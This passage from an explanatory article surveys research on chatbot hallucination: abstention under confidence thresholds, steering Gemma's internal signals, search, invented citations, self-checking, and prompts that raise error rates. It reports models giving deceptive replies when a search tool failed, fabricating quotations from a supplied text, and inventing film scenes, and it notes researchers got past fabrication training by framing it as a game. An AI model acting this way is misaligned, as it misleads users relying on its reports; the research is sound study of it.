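| Qwen3-Next 80B | 66% | 40% | 16% | 44% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68% | 14% | 4% | 82% | 77% |

(The last column follows from the other figures. The paper itself gives about 60% for Gemma and 73% for Qwen, which don't match its own counts.)

GPT-4o gave 23 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but 34 fewer correct ones. If it had withheld the same number of answers at random, it would have answered 28% of the questions correctly and 16% incorrectly, so its choice of which questions to skip was only slightly better than chance.

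Even so, GPT-4o's abstentions did depend on its confidence. An increase of ten percentage points in its Phase 1 confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues checked other possible explanations: how often GPT-4o got each question right over 20 runs, how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and the question's subject and wording. Confidence had about ten times as much effect as any of these.

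The same warning led models to abstain at very different levels of confidence. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%, compared with 74% for DeepSeek, 68% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma. A phrase such as "better to be safe than sorry" evidently doesn't set the same threshold for every model. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions with this prompt, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

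Phase 3 tested whether confidence causes abstention or merely accompanies it. Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma because they needed access to the model's internal activity. They selected 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining (average probabilities of 64% and 12%) and 25 on which the two were almost equal (29% and 27%). Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The researchers subtracted the second group's average activity from the first's to get a "high-confidence" vector, then reversed it to get a "low-confidence" one.

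They added these vectors to Gemma's own activity while it answered 500 other questions with the Phase 2 prompt. The vectors were at most about 6% of the size of that activity. Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions with no steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

| Steering | Abstained | Correct | Wrong | Right, of questions answered |
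|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | 20% | 14% | 59% |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | 50% | 43% | 54% |

The share of all questions that Gemma answered wrongly therefore tripled between the two extremes, mainly because a small change in internal activity had a large effect on how often Gemma answered. The accuracy of its answers changed by only about five percentage points.

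Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. This breakdown is partly circular, because the model's "confidence" in the abstention option is just its probability of choosing to abstain. They also derived the steering vector by comparing that probability with the probability of the best answer, so the vector may represent a general willingness to answer as well as confidence in being right. The experiment's evidence that a controllable internal signal governs abstention is stronger than its evidence that this signal is purely confidence.

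In Phase 4, the prompt included a threshold from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten. It instructed the model to silently estimate how likely its answer was to be correct, and to give the answer only if the estimate was above the threshold. Otherwise, the model was to choose "5", which meant asking a better-informed model for advice.

Higher thresholds did produce more abstentions. To see how precisely the models followed the number, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve that can be written as

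P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(T − T₅₀)/τ))

where T is the threshold in the prompt, T₅₀ is the threshold at which the model abstains half the time, and τ measures how gradual the change is. T₅₀ depends on the model's confidence C. For GPT-4o it was about 1.80 × C − 97.6, with both in percent, so at 80% confidence it was 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have T₅₀ equal to C and τ close to zero.

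The table applies the fitted curves to answers in which the model has 80% confidence. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's values for T₅₀ and τ.

| Model | Threshold at which it abstained half the time | Abstained at a 0% threshold | Abstained at a 100% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 13% | 65% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 67% | 9% | 75% |
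| Gemma 3 27B, reworded prompt | 54% | 4% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 18% | 85% |

Every model was too cautious at this level of confidence, abstaining half the time even when the threshold was below its confidence. DeepSeek came closest to the right midpoint, but changing the threshold had only a weak effect on how often it answered. It would still answer about a third of these questions if told to answer only when more than 100% sure, which is impossible. The answers GPT-4o still gave became only about one percentage point more accurate for every ten points added to the threshold.

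Gemma's result depended on the prompt's wording. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, and on about 34% at higher ones. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 produced more than 80% abstention at a threshold of 100%. The original prompt's rule began with "if you are more than T % confident", and the winning paraphrase's with "should your confidence be above". A person would take these to mean the same thing. Phase 3 had shown that Gemma has an internal signal that controls abstention, so the first prompt seems to have failed Goldberg's second condition.

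### Forming confidence and applying a threshold

Kumaran and colleagues explain these results with two stages. In the first, the model forms an answer and some level of confidence in it. In the second, it compares that confidence with a threshold and either answers or abstains. The steering vectors in Phase 3 acted mainly on the first stage, and the stated thresholds in Phase 4 acted mainly on the second.

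The main evidence is that confidence measured in Phase 1, before the prompt mentioned abstaining, predicted what the model did under every threshold in Phase 4. For GPT-4o, the threshold and the earlier confidence had effects of about the same size. Its top answer in Phase 1 was also its top answer among the four real options in 82% of Phase 4 trials, so the instruction mostly changed whether GPT-4o answered, and less often changed its top answer.

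The instruction may still affect confidence. Once a prompt contained a threshold, the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to the real answers changed with it. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a result of the decision to answer or abstain, but their measurements can't fully rule out that the threshold changed the model's confidence first.

The two stages still help explain earlier results. A model that keeps reporting the same confidence while ignoring a 100-point penalty appears to fail at the second stage. Zong and colleagues' five principles about honesty seem to have worked at that stage, because they made GPT-5 mini abstain more often but hardly changed how many questions it could get right when it had to guess. A search tool or a supplied document can affect the first stage, because it gives the model new evidence about the answer.

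The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested answered with a single number and had no room to reason. Current leading models usually reason before they answer, and may check or revise an answer as they do. Kumaran and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same two stages apply to such models. Researchers outside the companies can't repeat the steering experiment on closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because it requires access to the models' internal activity.

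### How well confidence separates right from wrong

Following a threshold perfectly would be of little use if the model's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right. A standard measure of this relationship is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from the model has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

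On the 1,000 test questions, AUROC was 0.75 for GPT-4o, 0.70 for Qwen, 0.68 for DeepSeek and 0.63 for Gemma. It was higher on the questions used for rescaling, at 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for Gemma. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer from Gemma, the wrong one has the higher confidence more than a third of the time.

The next table shows roughly what such values mean in practice. It assumes that a model gets 55% of questions right, as Gemma did, and that a program withholds the less confident half of the model's answers. It also assumes that confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

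| AUROC | Right, of the answers that remain |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 55% |
| 0.63 | 64% |
| 0.75 | 73% |
| 0.90 | 86% |
| 1.00 | 100% |

When a model's confidence signal has an AUROC of 0.63, withholding the least confident half of its answers leaves more than a third of the rest wrong, so the model can follow its confidence faithfully and still be confident in wrong answers. Rewording the threshold can't reduce these errors much unless it also improves the confidence signal.

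However, the model may not fully use the signal. By the same rough method, if GPT-4o had withheld its least confident answers in Phase 2 until it reached the same coverage, about 82% of the rest would have been right, compared with the actual 69%. In principle, a better instruction or an external program that applied the cutoff could recover some of that difference.

The difference may be partly because the models also relied on a poorer signal, the confidence they stated in words. This stated confidence was barely better than chance at identifying errors (AUROC 0.53 to 0.60), yet it helped predict abstention in all four models even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for the confidence in the models' output probabilities.

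Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma's internal activity predicted its errors better than its output confidence did. They trained a probe to predict whether an answer was correct from the model's activity just before it answered. The probe's best AUROC was 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for output confidence in the same analysis. Once they had accounted for the two kinds of confidence, the probe's score also didn't help predict whether Gemma would abstain. They found no additional information about Gemma's errors that a better prompt could have made use of, though a simple probe could have missed it.

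A signal can also be stronger for some kinds of question than for others. In the older Gemma 2B chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a component that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The component was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The questions in this analysis covered facts about films, cities and songs, and the signs of ignorance may be clearer when a model has never encountered a name than when it is choosing between two plausible award winners.

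A model with an internal signal for unfamiliar names may still not report that a name is unfamiliar. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a particular player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unfamiliar names.

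## Asking for sources, quotations and checks

Asking for evidence can improve the answer itself only if the request gives the model something new to read. "Use only the attached report" does this if a report is attached, and "search the web first" does it if the application has a search tool. On their own, "cite your sources" and "double-check your answer" give the model nothing new to read except its own words.

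### Working from a supplied document

With a document attached, a model can copy an answer instead of recalling one. If the user asks for exact quotations first, the relevant passages are in the reply before the model interprets them. Anthropic recommends this for documents of more than 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or very roughly 15,000 words. In its example, Claude extracts numbered quotations from a privacy policy, or writes "No relevant quotes found", and then bases its analysis only on what it extracted.

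Anthropic gives no measurements for this technique. Models already add few unsupported statements to a text when the task is simple. Vectara, which ranks models by how often they add such statements to summaries, found a rate of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. Models have more difficulty with long or contradictory documents.

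The model can also invent the quotation. In *GPT-5.2 Fabricated Text After Claiming Direct Source Access*, a user of OpenAI's forum reports that the model claimed to read from a supplied text, produced passages that weren't in it, and elaborated when questioned. One complaint doesn't show how common this is. The user can easily check a quotation by searching the document for the exact words. It takes longer to check that the passage answers the question and that the next paragraph doesn't contain an exception.

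### What search changes

Web search greatly reduces wrong answers to questions that a model would otherwise answer from memory. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gpt-5-thinking got 55% of SimpleQA questions right and 40% wrong without web access. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gets 95.1% right with search, so it can get at most about 5% wrong.

OpenAI also measured what share of the factual claims in longer replies were wrong when browsing was off. The table compares those figures with OpenAI's results for the same tests with browsing on.

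| Test | gpt-5-thinking, off → on | o3, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, broad concepts | 1.1% → 0.7% | 5.9% → 4.5% |
| LongFact, specific people, places and things | 1.4% → 0.8% | 7.9% → 5.1% |
| FActScore, biographies | 3.7% → 1.0% | 24.2% → 5.7% |

Search helped most with biographies, which require many specific facts about one person. The grader was o3 with a browsing tool, so o3 also graded its own replies.

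HalluHard's results are much less encouraging. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Every prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. For the first three subjects, an automatic judge looks up the sources, reads them in full where it can, and counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions, and the hallucination rate is a share of replies instead of claims.

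| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, without → with search | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 34% → 36% | 45% → 33% |
| Research questions | 75% → 53% | 84% → 30% |
| Medical guidelines | 74% → 49% | 86% → 29% |
| Programming | 32% → 16% | 26% → 29% |
| Average | 54% → 38% | 60% → 30% |

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% for the same GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing, in five areas that include law and finance. Both results can be right, because OpenAI counted factual errors in replies to typical ChatGPT prompts, while Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions for HalluHard and also counted claims that may be true but that the cited source doesn't support. HalluHard is more relevant to a user who intends to rely on the citations, and OpenAI's test to one who only wants a correct answer.

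Newer models still gain a lot from search. Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026), a commercial comparison from August, found that You.com's search service raised the accuracy of four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, by 34 to 76 percentage points. The service also narrowed the gap between the best and worst model from 48 points to 6. These gains don't necessarily mean fewer hallucinations, because some of the added right answers may have replaced abstentions rather than wrong answers.

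These comparisons all switch a search tool on or off. None tests what happens when a user types "search the web", which works only if the model then uses the tool. In Agent Ecosystem Testing, a very small test of an older OpenAI search model, the model skipped the search in two of three runs when the question was about a fact that doesn't change.

The browsing tool can also fail. OpenAI gave models questions that needed browsing and made every call to the tool return an error. The older o3 gave a deceptive reply 61% of the time, compared with 11% for gpt-5-thinking and about 9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In a similar test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra to mention that search was unavailable, with both at maximum reasoning effort.

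Even when the search works, the model can pick the wrong page. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes a multiple-choice test of models with web access. Failure to retrieve the information caused 39% of the errors, and reliance on a source that was on the right topic but didn't answer the question caused another 33%. Search did little to protect against false premises. On questions altered to include one, GPT-5 chose correctly 19% of the time, barely better than guessing among the six options, while Grok 4 chose correctly 70% of the time.

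### Invented references and real ones that don't fit

Asking for a source for every claim gives the reader something to check and might discourage claims the model can't support. But a model without search writes a reference the way it writes everything else, by continuing the text with plausible names, titles and journals.

In 2023, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Not all newer models did better. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models, without search access, for references in four fields and looked them up in three scholarly databases. GPT-5 mini invented the fewest, at 11%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the most, at 57%, up from 49% for its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. These rates are probably a little high, since a web search found that 8 of 75 references counted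 as invented were real.

Naser also asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 replies contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that the prompt induces this kind of hallucination. Leaving out the request does avoid false references, but it doesn't make the rest of the answer more accurate, and it removes a possible way to detect other false statements.

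All ten models also invented more works when asked for "recent and influential" ones than for "seminal and foundational" ones, with overall rates of 74% and 55%. Older, famous works appear more often in training data. Naser must have calculated these overall rates differently from the rates for each model, most of which are below 50%.

*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports a similar pattern in short literature reviews on mental health written by GPT-4o. The model invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which are less familiar subjects. Most of the invented references had a DOI, the permanent identifier that links to a published paper, and 21 of those 33 DOIs led to a real but unrelated article. A working link is therefore poor evidence that a reference exists,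 and searching for the exact title is a better test. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that when models cite real works, they are most accurate on the title and least accurate on the DOI.

Experts miss invented references too. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *CiteAudit* that such references have appeared in papers accepted at major machine learning conferences.

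Search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested more than 53,000 links from ten models and agents of 2024 and 2025. They counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of the page. This test would also count a few real pages that the archive had missed. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of links were invented, depending on the model or agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent, which searches in several steps and writes long reports, had the highest rate. It gave about 113 links per question, so a typical report contained about 15 invented ones.

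A working link to a real paper can still be attached to a claim that the paper doesn't support. HalluHard's results for research questions make it possible to separate the two failures. (The middle column is the total minus the share with a bad reference.)

| Model | Bad reference | Real reference that doesn't support the claim | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28% | 47% | 75% |
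| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6% | 46% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 23% | 30% |

For GPT-5.2, search replaced most of the bad references with real ones, but nearly half of all its claims still had a real source that didn't support them. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model can therefore find a real paper and make claims about its contents without having read it. The judge agreed with human readers on 88% of decisions about support, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the rates of bad references and unsupported claims is too large for grading errors to explain.

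"According to" prompting, a technique from 2023, adds a phrase such as "according to Wikipedia" to the question. The model doesn't open Wikipedia, but the phrase is meant to make it reproduce text it memorised from a reliable source. HalluHard tests a related idea more strictly by asking for specific sources. As the rows without search show, these two models from late 2025 mostly failed that test.

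### One question asked three ways

Suppose a user asks what share of GPT-4o's references in the mental health study were invented. The correct answer is 19.9%, or 35 of 176. This table uses made-up replies and real sources.

| Request | Possible reply | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | "About 28%." | Nothing in the reply itself |
| The paper attached, with "quote the sentence that gives the figure" | "Of the 176 citations provided by GPT-4o, 35 (19.9%) were fabricated." | Whether the sentence is in the paper, and whether it covers all the topics |
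| "Search the web and link your source" | "More than half", with a link to a news report | Whether the page exists, is about this study and supports the figure |

The first reply is wrong, but 28% is the rate for binge eating disorder, so it might look familiar to someone who had skimmed the paper. With the quotation, the user can find the sentence in a few seconds and see that it gives the overall rate.

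The third reply is wrong even though its source is real. Mallett (2025) reported the research in *Study* under the headline that ChatGPT fabricates references more than half the time, but the article gives the invented share as 19.9%. The 56% behind the headline also includes real references with mistakes, such as a wrong date or page number. A user who opened the link and read only the headline would think the answer was confirmed.

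### Reasoning first and checking afterwards

Asking a model to reason before it answers can help if writing out the steps exposes the mistake. In *Valuable Hallucinations*, Chen and Wang (2025) tested the open model Qwen2.5 on 450 questions from HalluQA, which includes many trick questions. One prompt only asked for an answer. The other told the model to describe its thought process, state its confidence, cite relevant information and keep to the facts. Hallucinated answers fell from 124 (28%) with the first prompt to 101 (22%) with the second.

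The difference is close to the margin of error, though using the same questions for both prompts makes the result somewhat firmer. Nearly two thirds of the corrected answers were to questions meant to mislead, which fits the idea that reasoning helps a model notice a trap more than recall a fact. The stated confidence had almost no correlation with the quality of the answers (0.009). The prompt made four requests at once, so it is impossible to tell which of them helped.

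More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce errors. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46% with reasoning off, 29% at the low setting, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at low, medium and high.

Reviewing a finished draft is a different request. The best-known version is Chain-of-Verification, also from 2023. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) sets out its four prompts:

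1. Answer the question.
2. Write questions that would check each fact in the answer.
3. Answer those questions independently, without being influenced by earlier replies.
4. Correct the original answer using the results.

The third step matters most, because a model that can see its first answer may repeat it. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. A user can partly reproduce the third step by asking the checking questions in a new chat. Naser found that when a model gave the same reference in at least two of three separate attempts, the reference was real 89% of the time.

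But even a new chat uses the same model. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues in general terms that a model checks and corrects an answer with the same internal representations that produced it, so it is poorly equipped to correct a mistake it is confident about.

Later tests of self-checking mostly fit this argument, although their results are better than it might suggest. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found improvements on tasks with explicit constraints, complex reasoning and word games, most consistently where an answer was easy to verify. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that repeatedly checked their answers got worse at recognising correct ones, but still corrected more answers than they made wrong. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which one self-correction prompt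 lowered performance, but another that told the model to keep an answer if very confident and otherwise update it raised performance slightly.

*Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports that, on factual questions, methods that probe a model's knowledge or compare its repeated answers reduce hallucinations mainly by making the model abstain, which also means it gives substantially fewer correct answers.

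Checks work much better when the model has something outside itself to check against. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether a link works and whether the Wayback Machine has a copy. The models could call it while answering 435 questions and replace any links that failed.

| Model | Dead links without the program | Dead links with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
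| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement for GPT-5.1 may be smaller than this, because the paper also classes 1.8% of the final links as probably invented, which doesn't fit with only 0.6% being dead. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, though most of a sample of these worked in an ordinary browser. The experiment didn't test asking the models to check their links without the program, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the request alone. Access to the program wasn't enough for the much smaller GPT-5 nano, which called it in an early trial but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, in some cases through as many as 14 rounds of correction.

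A link checker doesn't check whether a page supports the claim. For supplied documents, Anthropic suggests having Claude check each claim after drafting. Claude looks for a direct quotation that supports the claim, deletes any claim without one, and marks the gap with empty square brackets. If the user also asks to see the quotations, each remaining claim comes with a passage to look up.

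## Requests that raise the rate, on purpose or by accident

A user can also make a chatbot produce more false statements, either by asking for them outright or by asking for something that seems harmless, such as a short answer.

### False answers to order

Researchers often need false statements that sound like a chatbot's, and the easiest way to get them is to ask a chatbot. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023. The researchers had it answer questions from TruthfulQA and checked that the answers were correct. Then they asked for a "minor" hallucination, which changed the correct answer subtly, and a "major" one, which changed it obviously. In one example, the correct answer was that the sun looks white from space. The minor hallucination was that it looks pale violet, and the major one was that it looks neon green and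 space agencies have kept this secret.

The researchers got around ChatGPT's training against fabrication by presenting the task as a game. The resulting hallucinations were fairly convincing. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), 207 people gave the correct answers an average of 3.98, the minor hallucinations 3.29 and the major ones 2.56. Another 212 people, who were warned that the answers might be inaccurate, rated the minor hallucinations 3.13 and the major ones 2.30, but trusted the correct answers as much as the first group did.

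More recent models also write falsehoods on request. In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model each write two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. They then removed the labels and asked each model which of its own statements were true. For the films, each model's answers matched its original labels between 92% and 99% of the time, excluding "I don't know" replies. So the models could usually tell that the falsehoods they had written were false.

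False statements that a user asks for probably don't count as hallucinations. The user knows the statement is false, so it misleads people only if it later appears without a label saying so. It resembles an error despite knowledge, since the model could have answered correctly, but here the model gave a wrong answer because the user asked for one.

The companies' written rules allow many such requests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, meaning claims that Claude puts forward as true in its own voice. Persuasive writing and role-play that the user has set up don't count as lying. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, treats honesty as a default that a user can override with explicit instructions. Under either document, a user can presumably ask for three false facts about the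 sun to use in a quiz. The rules apply less clearly to a standing request to get some answers wrong, because the user wouldn't know which answers were wrong.

No one seems to have published a count of how often models from late 2026 comply with such requests, label the result as fiction, or refuse.

### Lying and hallucinating inside the model

*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) compared lying on request with hallucination inside three open models. Its main results are for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers gave the model true and false statements and recorded its activity at each layer. They subtracted the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones to get a "factuality direction", once with a prompt to be honest and once with a prompt to lie. They compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when directions are the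 same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

In the early layers, the honest and lying directions were almost parallel. From about the ninth layer, the lying direction began to turn away from the honest one, and by the later layers the two were nearly opposite. The model therefore seems to retrieve the truth first and then reverse it. The pattern appeared across many wordings of the instruction, including 156 for lying.

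The researchers saw the same pattern when they told the model to be sycophantic and then gave it a user's wrong opinion. They also saw it when the model had to describe an object's position from another person's point of view, a task that involves no falsehood. So the turn is probably a sign that the model is transforming an answer it already has, whether or not it is being deceptive.

Hallucination looked different from lying. Yang and colleagues sampled ten replies to each question and counted the answer as known if at least eight were right and unknown if at least eight were wrong. On the unknown questions, the model's activity separated true from false statements less clearly. The activity also formed curves instead of two groups along a straight line, so there was no single direction to compare. The researchers suggest that a lie alters something the model knows, whereas a hallucination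 comes from unstable or incomplete knowledge.

The lying test kept the statements and changed the prompt, while the hallucination test compared different statements, so the two tests are not equivalent. The label "unknown" is also questionable, because a model that guessed at random on true-or-false questions would get at least eight out of ten wrong only about 5% of the time. On many of these questions, the model may have consistently leaned towards the wrong answer, for example because of a common misconception.

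Llama sometimes answered truthfully when told to lie, and the main comparison excludes those cases. From the model's activity across layers, a simple classifier could distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed lies 90% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Even when the lie failed, part of the activity resembled that of a successful lie, so the instruction had affected the model's activity without changing its answer.

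The same change appeared when the researchers gave the model a role, such as a salesperson trying to earn commission, without telling it to lie. A developer who writes a prompt like that could get false statements without asking for them.

The hallucination "persona vector" described earlier comes from prompts that ask for fabrication, so it may represent something closer to lying than to ordinary error.

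### Asking for a particular error rate

No one seems to have published a test of the obvious instruction, "be wrong 30% of the time". The closest experiments come from education, where researchers want simulated pupils who make a realistic number of mistakes.

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 took. They told each model to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 would, and added, "The student may not always answer correctly."

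| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Real pupils | 68.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% |
| Random guessing | 37.8% |

Writing the whole prompt in Norwegian didn't solve the problem. The spread of the models' scores was also unrealistic, and random guessing came closer to the pupils' spread than any model did.

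Asking models to answer as a much weaker student made no more difference. An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, gave three models 379 algebra questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. They asked the models to answer as five kinds of student, from a near-expert to a "struggling student who has low mastery of most algebra concepts". The models got between 96.8% and 100% right for every kind of student.

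The model may have been trying to answer as a typical pupil would in the reading test and still got too few questions wrong. A typical pupil gets most questions right, so the most likely answer for that pupil is usually the correct one. To be wrong 31% of the time, the model would have to give a less likely answer on some questions. A model that sees one question at a time also has no record of its earlier mistakes. But this doesn't explain the algebra result, because a struggling student's most likely answer should often be wrong.

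*StudentSim* (2026) describes a broader explanation, called the "competence paradox", in which a capable model's tendency to reason well and be helpful overrides the description of what the student knows.

Simulated students can still be useful. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) used open models to estimate how hard maths questions were for real students. The estimates correlated with actual difficulty at up to 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12. Most of the models that were weaker at maths produced better simulations, which suggests that some of the realistic errors were the models' own. The simulated students' most common wrong answer matched the real students' on only 31% to 47% of questions.

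A more specific request can work much better. In an earlier experiment by Lu and Wang, described by An and colleagues, the prompt listed the topics a student had mastered and those that confused them. It asked the model to predict the student's answer instead of playing the student. The predicted answers were right 85% of the time on mastered topics and 11% of the time on confusing ones. Together with the experiments on lying, this suggests that models can give wrong answers when the prompt makes clear which answers should be wrong, but are much worse at spreading a given number of errors over a test without that guidance.

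### Short answers and confident users

Many people ask chatbots to be brief. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested how this request affects the answers of 17 models from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers work for Giskard, which sells testing for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in finding faults. Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French public investment bank Bpifrance helped fund the project.

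The researchers wrote 876 questions in English, French and Spanish from satirical articles and similar material. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. In their example, a model answered "Italy" and described a confidential agreement between the French and Italian leaders. About half of the prompts included a request for a short answer, such as "in a few words", and the rest didn't mention length.

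Asking for short answers made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%.

A second test used 580 false or controversial claims, including conspiracy theories and medical myths. The prompts stated the claims tentatively ("Could it be true that..."), stated them confidently ("I firmly believe that..."), or attributed them to a clever teacher. Confident wording made 10 of the models significantly worse at rejecting the claims, by up to 15%. The table combines the results of both tests.

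| Significantly worse with | Models |
|---|---|
| Both short answers and a confident user | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) |
| Short answers only | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick |
| A confident user only | GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 Max, the original DeepSeek V3 |
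| Neither | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B |

Doing worse with a confident user and doing worse when asked to be brief are evidently separate weaknesses. All three Claude models did worse when they had to be brief but not when the user was confident, and GPT-4o mini showed the opposite pattern. A model missing from a row may still have an effect too small for the test to detect.

In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's post about its own results, Dora (2025) suggests that a good rebuttal takes more words than a false answer. A model that has to be brief must therefore either give a short fabrication or refuse unhelpfully. That is plausible, but a rebuttal can also be short, such as "there was no such plan." Asking for a short answer may instead imply that a simple one exists. Moon found that models abstained less when asked to be brief, which fits either explanation.

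GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided by majority vote whether each answer was acceptable, and all three were also among the models tested. This overlap is a weakness, but it matters less for comparing two prompts on the same model than for ranking the models.

Giskard's follow-up *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (December 2025) reports little or no improvement in hallucination resistance from GPT-4o to GPT-5, from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, or from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that reason before answering were better at rejecting false claims that the user stated openly, but no better at rejecting those hidden in a leading question. The follow-up gives no new figures for short answers, so the size of their effect on hallucination in current models is unknown.

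### Scenes that aren't in the film

A leading question can be very short. Dutta and colleagues asked 12 models about their favourite characters and scenes in each of the 1,000 films, then asked, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" If necessary, they added that they meant the scene with an explicit reference. From scripts and subtitles, they estimated that 11.6% of the films mention Hitler.

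| Model | Confirmed a scene after the first question | Confirmed by the second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8% | 9% |
| Grok 4 | 34% | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 56% |
| Grok 3 | 43% | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 68% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 45% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 74% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 59% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65% | 79% |

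GPT-5 confirmed a scene in 68% of the films, so it must have invented one in at least 56% of them. Newer models weren't reliably better, since GPT-4o did better than GPT-5. On average, the second question raised the share of confirmations from 41% to 53%. (RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, a summary by the Rochester Institute of Technology, where most of the researchers work, calls this an increase of 28 percent. That is a relative increase, and the difference is about 12 percentage points.)

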